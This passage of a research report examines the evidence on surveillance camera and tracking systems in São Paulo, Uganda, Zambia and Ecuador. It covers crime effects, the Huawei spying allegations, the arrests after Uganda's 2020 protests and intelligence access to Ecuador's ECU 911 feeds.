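Pantaleão and Nunes used a difference-in-differences design to compare police stations in the city of São Paulo with stations in the state's other municipalities. They used the state security department's figures for theft, robbery, homicide, arrests of people caught in the act and arrests on warrants. The programme period ran from February 2024 to July 2025. They found no statistically significant effect on any of the five outcomes. The results did not change when they left out the municipalities that border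 the city, where crime might have moved, and month-by-month graphs showed no break after the programme began.

The difference-in-differences estimate is better evidence than the city's before-and-after figures. If robberies fell in São Paulo but the estimate showed no effect, they were probably falling in the rest of the state too. Smart Sampa led to about six arrests on warrants a day, but the city's total did not rise detectably compared with other places. Either the police would have found many of these people anyway, or six a day is too few to show up in the total.

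The programme may still have had an effect that the evaluation did not detect. Monteiro gives neither the size of the estimates nor their margins of error. If the margin was ten percentage points either way, the study could have missed a 5% fall in robbery, which would be a worthwhile benefit in a city of 12 million. All the stations with the programme are also in one city, so anything else that changed only in São Paulo would affect the estimate.

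The evaluation covers only about eight months of the search for wanted people, which produced the arrests. Facial recognition began in February 2024 only for missing people, and the search for wanted people started that November. An average over all 17 months would therefore show only about half of any effect that search had. A change starting that November should have been visible in the graphs, but a small one would be hard to see.

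A citywide comparison also dilutes any effect near the cameras, as it does in Lahore. By September 2025 the system had 40,000 cameras, half of which belonged to companies, shops, apartment blocks and private homes. Many of these were presumably in place before they joined the network, so thieves would have noticed no change in the street. Comparing police districts within the city, using the date each camera was installed or connected, would be a better test.

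Nunes is also not neutral, since CESeC has filed complaints about Smart Sampa. Biometric Update reports that CESeC and other groups have taken governments to court over facial recognition. That is a reason to see the full estimates, but the crime figures come from the state, and the city could use them to publish its own analysis.

### Why thousands of arrests may not reduce crime

Many of the people arrested were not wanted for crimes that frighten residents. In the second period, 203 of the 1,198 arrests, or 17%, were on warrants for robbery or theft. Another 595 were classed as "other". Lawyers from the Liberdade network, whose report AFP cites, say nearly all of these people owed child support, which is a civil matter in Brazil. The city's footnote lists child support alongside traffic, firearms and other offences but gives no numbers.

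The lawyers' claim is plausible. The city gives the reason for each outdated warrant, and child support accounted for 27 of the 53 in the first period and 44 of the 88 in the second. Child support warrants may go out of date more often than others, since people can pay what they owe, so they are probably a smaller share of valid warrants. Even so, a system used much of the time to find people who owe child support will do little about robbery. It may help some children, but nobody has measured whether it does.

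The number of robbers arrested is also small compared with the number of robberies. If each of the 113 people arrested on robbery warrants in the second period would otherwise have committed one robbery a month, imprisoning them all would prevent 113 robberies a month across the whole city. That is less than a tenth of the 1,205 robberies in the centre alone in February 2025, and a much smaller share of the city's total, so an evaluation could easily miss it. The effect would be large if all 113 would have committed a robbery every day, but a warrant may be years old and the person may have stopped.

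Deterrence is also limited, because the software recognises only people on the watchlist. A phone thief the police have never identified has no more to fear from it than from an ordinary camera. A wanted person can avoid the busiest places or cover their face, and a robber on a motorcycle already wears a helmet. Motorcycles made up 588 of the 703 vehicles seized with the help of the system, so reading number plates may be more useful than facial recognition against that kind of crime.

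More cameras have not led to many more arrests either. Between the first period and the second, the watchlist more than doubled and the number of cameras rose from about 21,000 to 40,000, but arrests on warrants rose by only 4%. The network did not reach its full size until September 2025, so part of the increase may have come later. The number of patrols may also limit arrests, as may the number of wanted people who still walk past cameras after a year of arrests.

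Smart Sampa costs about US$2 million a month to run, according to AFP. Dividing that by the monthly number of arrests on warrants gives roughly US$10,000 per arrest. The true cost per arrest is lower because the money also pays for other services. But if about half of these arrests are for offences such as unpaid child support, each arrest for a serious crime costs considerably more than the average.

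## Surveillance of opposition politicians and journalists in Uganda and Zambia

Uganda and Zambia publish nothing like São Paulo's data on how many people guards stop because of its system and why police release some of them. Most of the evidence therefore comes from journalists, police briefings and leaked documents. The best-known allegation is that Huawei employees helped both governments spy on their critics. It concerns phones and social media accounts, though campaigners and commentators often cite it as a warning about safe city cameras.

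### How police learned of Bobi Wine's concert plans

Bobi Wine, whose legal name is Robert Kyagulanyi Ssentamu, is a Ugandan pop star who entered parliament in 2017 and became the leading opponent of President Yoweri Museveni, in power since 1986. In August 2019, Parkinson, Bariyo and Chin reported in The Wall Street Journal how the authorities had found out what Wine was planning for a concert in December 2018.

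According to Ugandan security officials, a cyber unit at police headquarters in Kampala first tapped phone calls between Wine and other opposition politicians. Wine seemed to be arranging for them to speak at the concert, but he used street slang that the officers could not follow. A senior police commander then passed on a presidential order to get into Wine's WhatsApp and Skype accounts. Six officers tried for days with spyware and failed, so they asked for help from Huawei technicians who worked in the same offices. Within two days, the technicians got into a WhatsApp group named after Wine's band.

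WhatsApp encrypts messages between phones, so tapping the network is not enough to read them. Spyware on a phone can read them after the phone decrypts them. In the group chat, the officers found a list of 11 members of parliament whom Wine planned to bring on stage unannounced. Hundreds of police went to his beach club and arrested dozens of organisers and concertgoers, some before they arrived.

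The Journal's reporters interviewed more than a dozen senior security officials in several African countries, and quoted the Ugandan ones without naming them. They also read internal police documents that named the Huawei engineers, and one official showed them screenshots of the chats. The screenshots are good evidence that police had the messages. But police could have got the same screenshots from an informant in the group or a confiscated phone, so the evidence connecting Huawei's engineers to the messages is mainly the officials' word. The officials had no obvious reason to credit foreigners with their own unit's success.

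An early version of The Wall Street Journal's article described the spyware as Israeli-made. The newspaper later changed this to say that the spyware was modelled on Pegasus, a product of the Israeli company NSO Group, and added a correction saying that Uganda had not received Pegasus itself. The change leaves the spyware's maker uncertain but does not affect the claim about Huawei's staff.

### The bloggers in Zambia

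The Zambian targets were the bloggers who ran Koswe ("The Rat"), an opposition news site that had repeatedly criticised then-president Edgar Lungu. Two officials from the Cybercrime Crack Squad, a unit based at the telecommunications regulator, ZICTA, described the operation to Parkinson and colleagues.

In April 2019, they said, Lungu's press secretary asked the head of the unit and a senior Huawei technician for help. Huawei staff got into the bloggers' Facebook pages, found their phone numbers there and used another company's spyware to locate the phones. On 18 April, two Huawei technicians showed the phones' movements live on a map in the press secretary's office. Over the next few days, Huawei staff stayed in contact with police, who arrested the bloggers on the outskirts of Solwezi, a copper mining town in the north-west.

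The China Project's *Huawei helps African governments spy on opponents* (2019) reports that four people were arrested. The Journal's account covers the arrests but no charges or verdicts, so it is unclear whether a court ever tried them.

The evidence of Huawei's involvement is stronger in Zambia than in Uganda, because Zambia's ruling party, the Patriotic Front, announced it. The party wrote on Facebook that police and "Chinese experts at Huawei" had tracked the bloggers. Its spokesman, Antonio Mwanza, told the Journal that ZICTA worked with Huawei whenever the government wanted to find people who spread "fake news". The party may have exaggerated its success. Neither the post nor Mwanza mentioned spyware or hacked Facebook pages, and those details come only from the unnamed officials.

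### What Huawei and the two governments denied

Huawei said it had never engaged in hacking and had "neither the contracts, nor the capabilities" to do so. It also said an internal investigation had cleared its employees. IT-Online's *Huawei takes on The Wall Street Journal* (2019) quotes a legal letter to the newspaper in which the company said the article was not a fair or responsible account of its business in the two countries.

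Even if Huawei had no hacking contracts, its technicians could still have helped officers while working in their offices, as alleged. The Journal found no evidence that Huawei's executives in China knew of or approved the work, that the Chinese government was behind it, or that Huawei's network equipment had made it possible.

Before publication, a Ugandan government spokesman, Ofwono Opondo, confirmed that Huawei technicians worked with the police and intelligence agencies. He would not discuss interception, but he denied that the government was targeting Wine and said Wine was not important enough. After publication, a presidential spokesperson called the report "totally false", according to OODA Loop.

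Zambia's government spokesperson, Dora Siliya, called the article "malicious", according to Khaosod English's *Uganda, Zambia Dispute Huawei Spying Claim* (2019). ITWeb Africa's *Zambia denies spying allegations* reports that officials said they had never used ZICTA to spy on citizens. That denial is hard to reconcile with Mwanza's description of how ZICTA and Huawei tracked people down.

Huawei also said it had never sold safe city systems in Algeria, but Parkinson and colleagues read a classified report in which Ugandan and Algerian officials described Algeria's network as "Huawei's intelligent video surveillance system". Both statements could be true if Huawei supplied the equipment under another name or through another contractor, but its denials of safe city sales would then cover less than they seem to.

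### How a story about phones became one about cameras

Every step the Journal described in the two operations involved calls, messages, a Facebook page or a phone's location, and none used a street camera to find anyone. Huawei also said it had never sold a safe city system in Zambia. If that is true, the Zambian arrests cannot be evidence about its safe city platforms.

Some later accounts do not make this distinction. War on the Rocks (2020) summarised the Journal's work, together with reporting on Serbia, as a story about Huawei technicians installing facial recognition cameras. Unwanted Witness, a Ugandan privacy group, claims in a report that the authorities follow a person on camera and then hack the person's phone. Kisakye, who covered the report for The Observer in Kampala, gives no example of this. Police could do it but would rarely need to, since a hacked phone already reveals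 its owner's location.

Even so, Uganda developed the two kinds of surveillance at about the same time. Museveni signed the safe city contract with Huawei in May 2018. That July, work began on the new street cameras and on a digital surveillance unit at police headquarters. The unit opened in November, a month before Wine's concert. A government that buys a platform may also get resident engineers whom its police can ask for other favours.

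Uganda began intercepting communications without Huawei's help. According to officials and Unwanted Witness, security agencies put FinFisher, a European spyware product, on the Wi-Fi networks of several of Kampala's top hotels before the 2016 election to get into the phones of politicians, journalists and activists. The spyware could not read WhatsApp messages and reached only phones that joined those networks.

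### Uganda's US$126 million camera network

Uganda chose Huawei after a classified contest between two Chinese companies. It paid US$16.3 million of the US$126 million price up front. Its main loan, US$104 million, came from Standard Chartered, a British bank, rather than a Chinese state bank. The price exceeded the combined 2020 budgets of the ministries responsible for information technology and for science, according to Quartz Africa's reporting in Yahoo's *Uganda is using Huawei's facial recognition tech to crack down on dissent* (2020).

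Ugandan police said the cameras would slash violent crime, according to Reuters' *Uganda spends US$126 million on surveillance system with facial recognition from Huawei*. The Forum for Democratic Change, an opposition party, called the project "just a tool to track us, hunt us and persecute us" in a statement quoted in Biometric Update's *Uganda invests $126M in CCTV with facial biometrics from Huawei*. In a 2024 investigation with the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, Bloomberg reported that official figures did not appear to show any reduction in crime and that the government had never published the contract.

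The size of the network is uncertain. The Journal expected a new control centre to connect to more than 5,000 cameras with facial recognition, while Unwanted Witness counts 1,800 in Kampala. Museveni said the system had 83 monitoring centres and 522 operators.

### The arrests of November 2020

On 18 November 2020, two months before a general election, police arrested Wine at a campaign stop and accused him of breaking COVID-19 rules. Protests broke out in Kampala and other towns, and soldiers and police opened fire. The official death toll is 54. Museveni said 32 of the dead were rioters. The Daily Monitor's *Govt probe report on November riots leaks* describes a police report that counted 11 rioters among the dead and attributed 42 deaths to stray bullets.

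Within days, the police said in a tweet, reproduced in New Vision's *Police steps up operations over riots, looting*, that their commanders were trying "to identify protesters and looters" with public and private cameras, number plate readers and facial recognition. New Vision's *Over 800 held as police intensifies hunt for rioters* reports that the police spokesman, Fred Enanga, repeated this at a briefing and gave the number of arrests as 836.

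This is a clear admission that police used the cameras after a political protest, and they had no reason to invent it. They said they were looking for protesters as well as looters. But Enanga did not say how many of the 836 people the cameras had helped to find. Quartz Africa wrote that they had helped to trace "some of" them. Biometric Update's *Ugandan police accused of using facial recognition system to fuel rights abuses* cited that article but credited the system with more than 836. The Observer's *Huawei on the spot for tracking Bobi Wine protesters* (2020) put the number of people arrested through Huawei's facial recognition higher still, at more than 1,000.

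The Independent's *Forty captured on CCTV cameras arrested for attacks on police officers* gives a much smaller figure. When it was published in Kampala, the total stood at 577, and officers had arrested 40 people, about 7%, after reviewing footage. The platform may not have contributed to all 40 arrests, because officers can recognise a face in a recording without any software, and police also used private cameras. The share could have risen later as investigators worked through more footage.

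The number of people charged kept growing:

| Source of the figures | Arrested | Charged | Sent to prison to await trial | Cleared and released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police briefing, days after the protests | 836 | 362 | 330 | – |
| Museveni's address, 29 November | 1,014 | 843 | 699 | 21 |
| Police report, 5 December | – | 901 | 734 | 21 |

The 21 people police cleared were about 2% of those arrested by 29 November. That is the minimum share of arrests that were mistaken, since courts had not yet heard the other cases. Unlike São Paulo's figures, these do not show whether a false match led to any of the mistaken arrests.

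### One arrest, step by step

The best-documented arrest came after a man hit a police officer, Consolata Kasule, with a hammer as she cleared a roadblock in central Kampala. Police cameras and bystanders' phones recorded the attack, and the video spread on social media. In the Daily Monitor's *How police tracked man with a hammer*, a police spokesman said that officers had analysed the footage and were waiting for a motorcycle taxi rider, Benson Kasozi, to reappear, and that "the system detected him" when he came to work the next day.

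Police therefore tie Kasozi's arrest directly to the platform. The spokesman did not say whether the software had raised an alert or an operator had seen Kasozi on a screen. Police might well have found him anyway, because he had gone back to his usual workplace while people across the country were watching the video. They did not need a camera for the second arrest, because Kasozi, after a day in custody, led officers to the rented room of another rider, Emmanuel Simbwa, and they arrested Simbwa at the door.

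Police accounts of who had done what also changed. The Independent reported that Kasozi had wielded the hammer. Kasozi admitted taking part but denied hitting the officer, and police later said that Simbwa had confessed to it. If police were wrong at first, they had misinterpreted the video, not mismatched a face, so more accurate face matching would not have prevented the mistake.

Prosecutors first charged Simbwa and three other men, but not Kasozi, with aggravated robbery. They alleged that the men had stolen Kasule's phone, according to the Daily Monitor's *Suspected attacker of a police officer remanded*. The men spent six months in prison without trial before a court granted bail. Anderah's *Five people charged for attempting to kill police officer* reports that prosecutors then charged five men with attempted murder, which they denied. The court told them to return that October. Although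 the attack was on video, police had not finished investigating almost a year later.

### Ill-treatment, and other arrests that police linked to video

Ugandan detainees have often reported abuse. Human Rights Watch documented unlawful detention in secret "safehouses", where officials stole from detainees and extorted money from their families. Biometric Update reported accusations that police had used facial recognition to track and arrest protesters in 2020 and had tortured them. Torture after an arrest is plausible given this record, but neither account identifies anyone who was beaten after a camera alert led to their arrest.

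A commentary from New York University's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice concluded that fears about the cameras "came true" in November 2020. It is right that police used the cameras after a protest. Its broader claim that the cameras made the mass arrests possible is an inference, and the figure of 40 out of 577 is evidence against it.

Police mentioned video in two other cases that winter. In early November they said that cameras had filmed people attacking a procession of Museveni's supporters and that they had already arrested two suspects, according to the Daily Monitor's *Police to hunt NRM supporters' attackers* (2020). On 30 December they arrested 90 people linked to Wine's party, the National Unity Platform, in connection with campaigning in Kalangala, an island district in Lake Victoria. The Ug Post's *Police finishes interviewing Kalangala NUP suspects* mentions "surveillance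 videos" and intelligence leads but doesn't identify the source of the videos. Police probably didn't need software to find 90 people from a campaign team whom they detained together, though they may have used video as evidence afterwards.

An unnamed Huawei official told The Observer that the company's job was only to supply the technology and that its staff had no part in the crackdown. Quartz Africa's source in Kampala said Huawei staff were still installing equipment at the time. Both statements could be true, and there is no evidence that Huawei employees helped identify protesters.

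### Adding a face from the national identity register

Police usually build watchlists from photographs of people they have already arrested, which would exclude many lawyers and journalists. Bloomberg and Lighthouse Reports learned of a way around this limit when officers demonstrated the Huawei system at a science fair in Kampala in November 2023.

Two officers said they could follow someone who was not in the police database by getting a photograph from the national identity register and entering it into the camera system. The system would then notify them whenever a camera recognised the person. A third said he could open identity records from his own computer and had looked people up for friends without a court order. About 60% of Ugandans had enrolled in the register, because they need an identity card to buy a SIM card, vote or get medical treatment.

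Facial recognition is much better suited to following one person than to searching a crowd for a thousand people. At one false match per million comparisons, a watchlist with one name produces one false alert for every million passers-by, while a watchlist with a thousand names produces a thousand. The errors that frustrate ordinary policing would therefore hardly hinder an officer tracking a single politician.

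Rosemary Kisembo, who ran the identity authority, denied that police had easy access, saying that they always needed a court order and that the system logged every search. However, a 2022 report by Uganda's Auditor General found that 67 companies and public bodies had irregular access to the register, and 41 of them had no agreement governing how they could use it. An independent body could resolve the dispute if it were able to inspect the log.

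Bloomberg also reported that the cameras were concentrated on roads near the homes of leading opposition figures. Together with the officers' accounts, this shows that police could track a politician in this way, but not that they have, because none of the officers named a politician or journalist whose photograph they had entered.

### Journalists, writers and lawyers

In 2022 the Ugandan journalist Agather Atuhaire revealed that parliament had spent about US$737,000 on two luxury cars for its speaker and a member of the speaker's staff. The speaker ordered a criminal investigation, which produced a 50-page file that Bloomberg's reporters later saw. Investigators had tracked Atuhaire's movements, phone records and social media accounts without a court order. Bloomberg does not specify whether they used cameras or phone data to track her movements. Atuhaire's landlord evicted her, and she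 now checks her car mirror to see whether anyone is following her.

In December 2021 military police took the novelist Kakwenza Rukirabashaija from his home a day after he insulted Museveni's son on Twitter. He spent about a month in detention, where he says his captors tortured him, and later fled to Germany. Strangers have since sent him screenshots that appear to show the locations of his relatives' phones and tablets.

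Nick Opiyo, a lawyer who has represented Wine, was collecting evidence of the November 2020 killings when armed officers seized him in a Kampala restaurant that December. They accused him of money laundering, and the government dropped the charges nine months later. Months before his arrest, thieves had taken his laptops and phones, and a location tool showed the devices at military intelligence headquarters. The stolen devices are a more likely source of information on Opiyo's work than a street camera, although a camera could have shown officers where he was.

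In January 2020, police also arrested journalists covering Wine's meetings simply because they were present, and reportedly ordered at least one to delete his footage, according to Human Rights Watch.

### Uganda's 2026 election and the arrests that followed

Before the January 2026 election, in which Wine again stood against Museveni, security forces arrested more than 400 people for attending opposition rallies or seeming to support Wine's party. Amnesty International's *Authorities Subjecting Opposition Supporters to "Brutal Campaign of Repression" Ahead of Elections* (2026) takes that count from the party and an independent civil society group. Witnesses described officers firing tear gas into crowds and forcing people into trucks. Police beat one man who had been walking home from work, and his medical records confirmed a broken arm. Nobody in the report described an arrest that began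 with camera surveillance, and police surrounding a rally can see who is there without cameras.

Museveni stayed in office, and the army became more prominent in arrests. Human Rights Watch's *Uganda* (2026) reported in July that security forces had unlawfully seized at least five critics since mid-June. The army had also raided and besieged the country's largest independent media company until it stopped work.

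Soldiers took Erias Lukwago, a former mayor of Kampala, from his house, according to allAfrica's *Under What Circumstances Can Security Agencies Other Than the Police Arrest People* (2026), so they needed only his address to find him. allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) reports that security agents allegedly abducted Miria Matembe, a 72-year-old former minister, after she criticised Museveni's son, the head of the army, in a video. Her public words were enough to draw the authorities' attention, as in many Kenyan cases.

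The case of Muwanga Kivumbi, a deputy president of Wine's party, is harder to assess because soldiers seized him on the road. On 10 July, the day after a court released him on bail, they dragged him from his car at a police roadblock outside Kampala. Police told a court that they were not holding him, according to Human Rights Watch's *Uganda's Military Forcibly Disappears Opposition Politician* (2026). He reappeared after 19 days, and prosecutors charged him with inciting violence and managing an unlawful society, Human Rights Watch reported in August.

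The soldiers may have known his route from cameras, his phone, a tracker in his number plate or an informant, or they may have followed him from court. Human Rights Watch does not attribute the arrest to any of these.

Police made far more arrests in an ordinary anti-crime operation that June, detaining over 2,300 people around Kampala in two weeks, according to allAfrica's *More Than 2,300 Arrested As Kampala Crime Fears Trigger Major Security Crackdown* (2026). Police increasingly rely on cameras, according to the article, but the operation targeted crime hot spots, so they probably made the arrests more by rounding people up than by matching faces.

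### Number plates that report their own location

Uganda's newest tracking system locates vehicles without cameras. The country's digital number plates come with a device that reports the vehicle's location over the mobile phone network. Museveni's office ordered a ministry to sign a ten-year, US$250 million contract with a Russian company, Joint Stock Company Global Security, and the system launched in November 2023. Bloomberg reported that the location data is linked to the owner's national identity record.

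Vehicle owners pay 714,300 shillings (roughly US$200) for a set of plates and tracking devices. According to allAfrica, the tracker accounts for about 350,000 shillings and two Bluetooth beacons for another 130,000, while the plates account for only 74,000. Tracking equipment therefore makes up about two-thirds of the price.

In October 2026, members of parliament who doubted that the system worked went to the police command centre to watch it. *MPs test out digital number plate tracking system* (Ochwo, 2026) reports that their committee concluded it could track vehicles effectively. Police said they had recovered 337 of 375 stolen vehicles, or 90%, according to *Digital Number Plates* (2026), a sponsored article in New Vision. We cannot tell how much the trackers added without the recovery rate for cars with ordinary plates, though a device that transmits its own position could well make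 a large difference.

The same ability makes the plates a serious risk to government critics. *Uganda is tracking its vehicles* (Kisakye, 2026) reports a warning from Thraets, a group that investigates the misuse of data, that no law sets out who may look at the locations. Museveni has said that the plates are mainly for national security, according to allAfrica. Kahinda Otafiire, the minister for internal affairs when the contract was signed, told parliament that the police had no part in the purchase (Parliament of Uganda, 2026). None of the arrests of politicians or journalists described here has a documented connection to a plate tracker. If police did use one, the defendant would probably find out only if a witness admitted it in court, as an officer did about phone tracking in Kenya.

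### Zambia since the Koswe arrests

Lungu lost power in 2021, and his successor, Hakainde Hichilema, has also faced criticism over the arrest of journalists. Police detained Thomas Zgambo, who investigates corruption for the online outlet Zambian Whistleblower, for nearly two weeks without charge. A day after arresting him, they demanded access to his phones and other devices, according to Human Rights Watch. The demand suggests that they did not already have his messages, or at least could not use them in court.

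Zambia decriminalised defamation of the president in 2022, but Freedom House found that police still arrested journalists, opposition leaders and ordinary internet users for insulting him online. As in the Koswe case, the authorities were reacting to what people had published, but in these cases nobody has reported that Huawei staff helped to find them.

In July 2026, weeks before the August general election, the Zambian authorities charged MacPherson Mukuka, a journalist at the state broadcaster, under a cybercrime law passed the previous year. The charge reportedly concerned a private conversation that someone had recorded and posted on social media (Amnesty International, *Zambia*, 2026). Investigators could have started from the post, without any surveillance, and Amnesty International objected to the law. It is unclear how far the authorities monitored opposition politicians during the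 election, or whether Huawei employees still work at the regulator, where they made up about half the staff of the 40-person data centre in 2019.

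## Ecuador's emergency cameras and its intelligence service

The effect of a change of government on a surveillance system is better documented in Ecuador than in Zambia. President Rafael Correa, who governed from 2007 to 2017, built ECU 911, a national emergency line and camera network, with a Chinese state company and a Chinese loan. Police and dispatchers used its video, and so did an intelligence agency that had tracked Correa's opponents. His successor, Lenín Moreno, closed the agency, but reporters found that intelligence officers were still receiving the video.

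### How Ecuador acquired ECU 911

Ecuadorian officials visited Beijing in 2008 and saw the surveillance system the city had set up for the Olympic Games. China offered to finance a similar one if CEIEC, a Chinese state-owned contractor, built it. Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane (2023) interviewed officials involved in the project for *La cooperación entre Ecuador y China en tecnologías de seguridad*. They report that Ecuador also studied systems in several other countries and copied British practice for the cameras and American practice for the emergency line. Britain's College of Policing later sent specialists to train the camera operators.

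Ecuador used to have several emergency numbers, each with patchy service. With ECU 911, the police, fire brigades, health services and Red Cross could be reached through one number. The first centre opened near Guayaquil in February 2012. By 2016 the network had received about 62 million calls, of which 10 million were emergencies that needed a response, roughly 5,500 a day.

AidData's *CDB provides $240 million loan to set up security service ECU 911* attributes the funding for ECU 911 to the China Development Bank, probably as part of a US$2 billion loan from 2011. The loan ran for eight years at a fixed 7.16%, almost three times the rate Nigeria pays for its police network. To secure the loan, Ecuador's state oil company had to sell PetroChina at least 72,000 barrels a day. The proceeds went into an account with the lender, where the balance had to stay at or above 130% of the next quarterly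 repayment.

Huawei supplied many of the cameras. AidData lists about US$1.6 million in direct sales from Huawei to ECU 911 from 2014 to 2016, less than 1% of the loan, though CEIEC may have bought more Huawei equipment under its own contract. In 2016, the comptroller's office examined two of the construction contracts, one of them with CEIEC. Prosecutors also opened a preliminary money-laundering inquiry, according to Periodismo de Investigación, an Ecuadorian site critical of Correa.

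The network has 16 centres. Counts of its cameras range from about 4,300 in April 2019 press reports to 4,730 that August, and the total later reached about 6,400. More than 3,000 people worked in the centres in 2019, presumably including call-takers and dispatchers as well as camera monitors.

### What the reporters saw and what they were told

In April 2019 Paul Mozur, Jonah Kessel and Melissa Chan reported in The New York Times that video from Ecuador's emergency cameras also went to the National Intelligence Secretariat, known as Senain. According to The Verge, they discovered this by accident when a reporter, during an interview in the agency's unmarked bunker, adjusted what he thought was a dimmer switch. A frosted window cleared, revealing agents watching feeds from cameras meant to help the police.

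Jorge Costa, a former head of Senain, confirmed that the agency had a "mirror version" of the police system, according to Ecuador Times' *Espionage to detractors of the correismo was forged from the Ecu 911* (2019). An intelligence official also acknowledged to Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane in 2022 that the agency had this access, so there is little doubt about it. A mirror is a live copy, so police operators would not necessarily know that anyone else was watching. ECU 911 had custody rules for its recordings, but these would do little to control an agent who could watch live.

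The evidence that Senain used the cameras against opponents is weaker. It rests mainly on the account of Mario Pazmiño, a retired colonel and former intelligence officer who had accused Correa's government of complicity in drug trafficking. He told the reporters that in 2013 an ECU 911 camera near his home pointed at the floor where he lived. Ecuador Times adds that the neighbourhood had no crime problem, which makes the camera's position suspicious. A log of where the camera pointed, or a written order to watch him, would be much better evidence.

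Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane call the Times article biased, partly because the reporters did not consult anyone from Correa's side. The intelligence official said that agents rarely used the video because it contained no strategic information. She had a reason to play down its use. Her account is still plausible, because a street camera can show who visits a critic but not what they are planning.

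The researchers also argue that Ecuadorians designed and ran the system, so China did not impose an authoritarian model on them. Their interviews support this, but a government can misuse a system it designed itself.

Senain had surveillance tools besides the cameras. A 2015 leak revealed that Ecuador had hired Hacking Team, an Italian company whose spyware reads calls and emails on a person's device, according to Global Voices, an international network of writers. Periodismo de Investigación (2021) describes confidential reports on the journalist Fernando Villavicencio and the legislator Cléver Jiménez from December 2013 to April 2014. These cases, like those in Uganda and Zambia, are not evidence about the cameras.

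The reporters also visited the control room in Quito, where 30 police officers were available to check 800 cameras. A 2020 report by U.S. Senate Democratic staff concluded that the system was probably better suited to spying on individuals than to fighting crime. A small staff can follow one person more easily than it can watch 800 cameras. But the shortage of staff does not prove that the cameras failed to deter anyone. If all 30 officers were on duty at once, each had about 27 cameras, well below the 69 per operator in Medellín.

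### What happened to the feed after Correa

Moreno had been Correa's vice president and won the presidency with his support, but soon broke with him. In March 2018 he abolished Senain and replaced it with a Strategic Intelligence Centre, according to Primicias' *El Gobierno de Lasso, ante el dilema de reformar el sistema*. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2018* found that government harassment of critics online had eased under Moreno.

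However, the Times did its reporting while Moreno was president, so the agents behind the window were working for his government. The reporters' own observations are therefore evidence about Moreno's government, while the allegations about Correa's depend on what people told them. According to Global Voices, the agency was still receiving the video while Moreno's government was investigating the agency's past abuses.

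Days after the article appeared, Moreno said that ECU 911 had been used in a "perverse way" to spy on political opponents, and that such practices had ended under him. This was an important admission by a head of state, though he was in open conflict with Correa and had a strong motive to blame him. Global Voices could find no evidence beyond Moreno's word that the spying had ended.

Closing the intelligence agency did not remove the means of political spying, because emergency dispatchers and spies can use the same cameras and video feeds. To prevent such spying, a government would have to disconnect the intelligence service from the cameras, or log each time its officers watch and let an independent body check the log. Without these safeguards, the spying may stop only because a new president has less interest in watching the last one's critics, and a later president could resume it with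 the same equipment.

Ricardo Camacho, a security analyst, told Ecuadorian reporters that Senain needed an audit to reveal its spying. Martha Roldós, a former legislator who says the agency spied on her too, said Moreno owed citizens an explanation. Global Voices reports that neither Correa nor his successors held a public investigation of the Hacking Team purchase, and that the attorney general did not open one.

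Officials have also been inconsistent about what the cameras can do. Accounts of the Times investigation said ECU 911 might add facial recognition later. But more than a year earlier, Mai had reported in the South China Morning Post that the network's deputy director said it was already in use in Cuenca and at the airports in Quito and Guayaquil. According to Global Voices, the authorities deny using facial recognition in responses to information requests but say at public events that they do use it. This inconsistency makes their assurances about who watches the video harder to accept.

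CuencaHighLife's *ECU911 security system suffers protest damage* reports that people destroyed 80 cameras and vandalised two monitoring facilities during the protests of October 2019. In the same period, ECU 911 received a record 470,800 calls, mostly about vandalism, blocked roads and people who needed an ambulance. An ECU 911 official later told Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane that the network had been central to the country's response to the protests, as it had been after the 2016 earthquake. For the protests, that role could have included sending ambulances, watching demonstrators or both.

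### Running the network without its builder

CEIEC wrote the software that connects the parts of the system and gave ECU 911 the source code, so in theory Ecuador could have maintained the software alone. But its technicians never changed the code themselves, and CEIEC's staff made changes at their request.

The support contract ended in December 2018, and Ecuador did not renew it because officials thought CEIEC had raised its price arbitrarily. In November 2020 the United States imposed sanctions on CEIEC over its work for Venezuela's government, which made a new agreement harder because Ecuador uses the US dollar. An ECU 911 official said that upgrading without CEIEC would mean replacing all the equipment. *The Impact of China’s Digital Security Model in Ecuador* (2026), by the digital rights group Autonomía Digital, describes the result as technological, financial and operational dependency.

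Even so, the network has lasted better than those in Lahore and central Nairobi. A legislator said in 2021 that 17% of the cameras, about 1,000, were past their useful life. More than 6,000 were active in November 2026, according to *Más de 6 000 cámaras del ECU 911 vigilan la jornada electoral* (Clavijo, 2026). If the total is still about 6,400, more than 90% are active, though some of those may produce a poor picture.

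### Claims about crime and response times

Three different figures for the fall in crime have circulated:

| Claimed fall in crime | Period | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | After ECU 911 opened | Chinese article citing Ecuador's security ministry and statistics institute |
| 11.8% | From the start of ECU 911 to January 2018 | Ecuador's statistics institute, cited by AidData |
| 13% | 2017 and 2018 | Francisco Robayo, a leading figure at ECU 911 |

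The Chinese article, hosted by the Quito university USFQ, and AidData both cite the statistics institute but give very different results. Robayo's figure covers an unspecified range of offences and comes from the Times investigation, as summarised by SilvanoHdz (2019) in *Hecho en China y exportado a Ecuador* on a Mexican university's website. All three figures are before-and-after comparisons, with the same weakness as Huawei's 46% for Nairobi.

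A controlled study by Rodriguez-Martinez and Dominguez found that cameras reduced reported crime within 500 metres by 12.6%. If they had no effect farther away, they must have reduced crime nationally by less than 12.6%, because some crime happens more than 500 metres from any camera. In that case, the cameras could not have caused a national fall of 24% or 13%, and could have caused one of 11.8% only if about 94% of the country's crime took place within 500 metres of a camera. The emergency line and faster dispatch may have reduced crime everywhere, but the study could not measure that.

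Later events also weaken the official claims. The International Crisis Group (2025) reports that Ecuador's homicide rate reached a record before falling in 2024, and that violence remained high. ECU 911 was running throughout, so crediting it with the fall before the rise on timing alone would also mean blaming it for the record. Drug trafficking and the growth of criminal groups are much better explanations for the rise.

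The claims about speed are more plausible, because a single emergency number and a shared dispatch room remove steps that used to take time. *ECU911 System in Ecuador*, published on the Chinese government's Belt and Road Portal, claims that the system sends help within three minutes in more than 87% of cases. The article hosted by USFQ claims that more than half of police officers arrive within ten minutes, whereas the process used to take over two and a half hours.

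That comparison is between the faster half of today's responses and a single older figure, with no indication of whether the older figure was an average or a bad case. Ambulance, fire and police records from before 2012 would provide a proper baseline. Researchers could also use the staggered opening dates of the 16 centres, as the Montevideo study did with cameras.

### More cameras and wider access during the violence

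President Daniel Noboa has responded to the violence with joint military and police operations and wider access to cameras. In 2024, his Decree 397 ordered local governments to share their video systems with ECU 911. Primicias' *Unas 50.000 cámaras serán parte del sistema unificado de vigilancia* reported a planned total of at least 50,000 cameras, about eight times the number ECU 911 runs itself.

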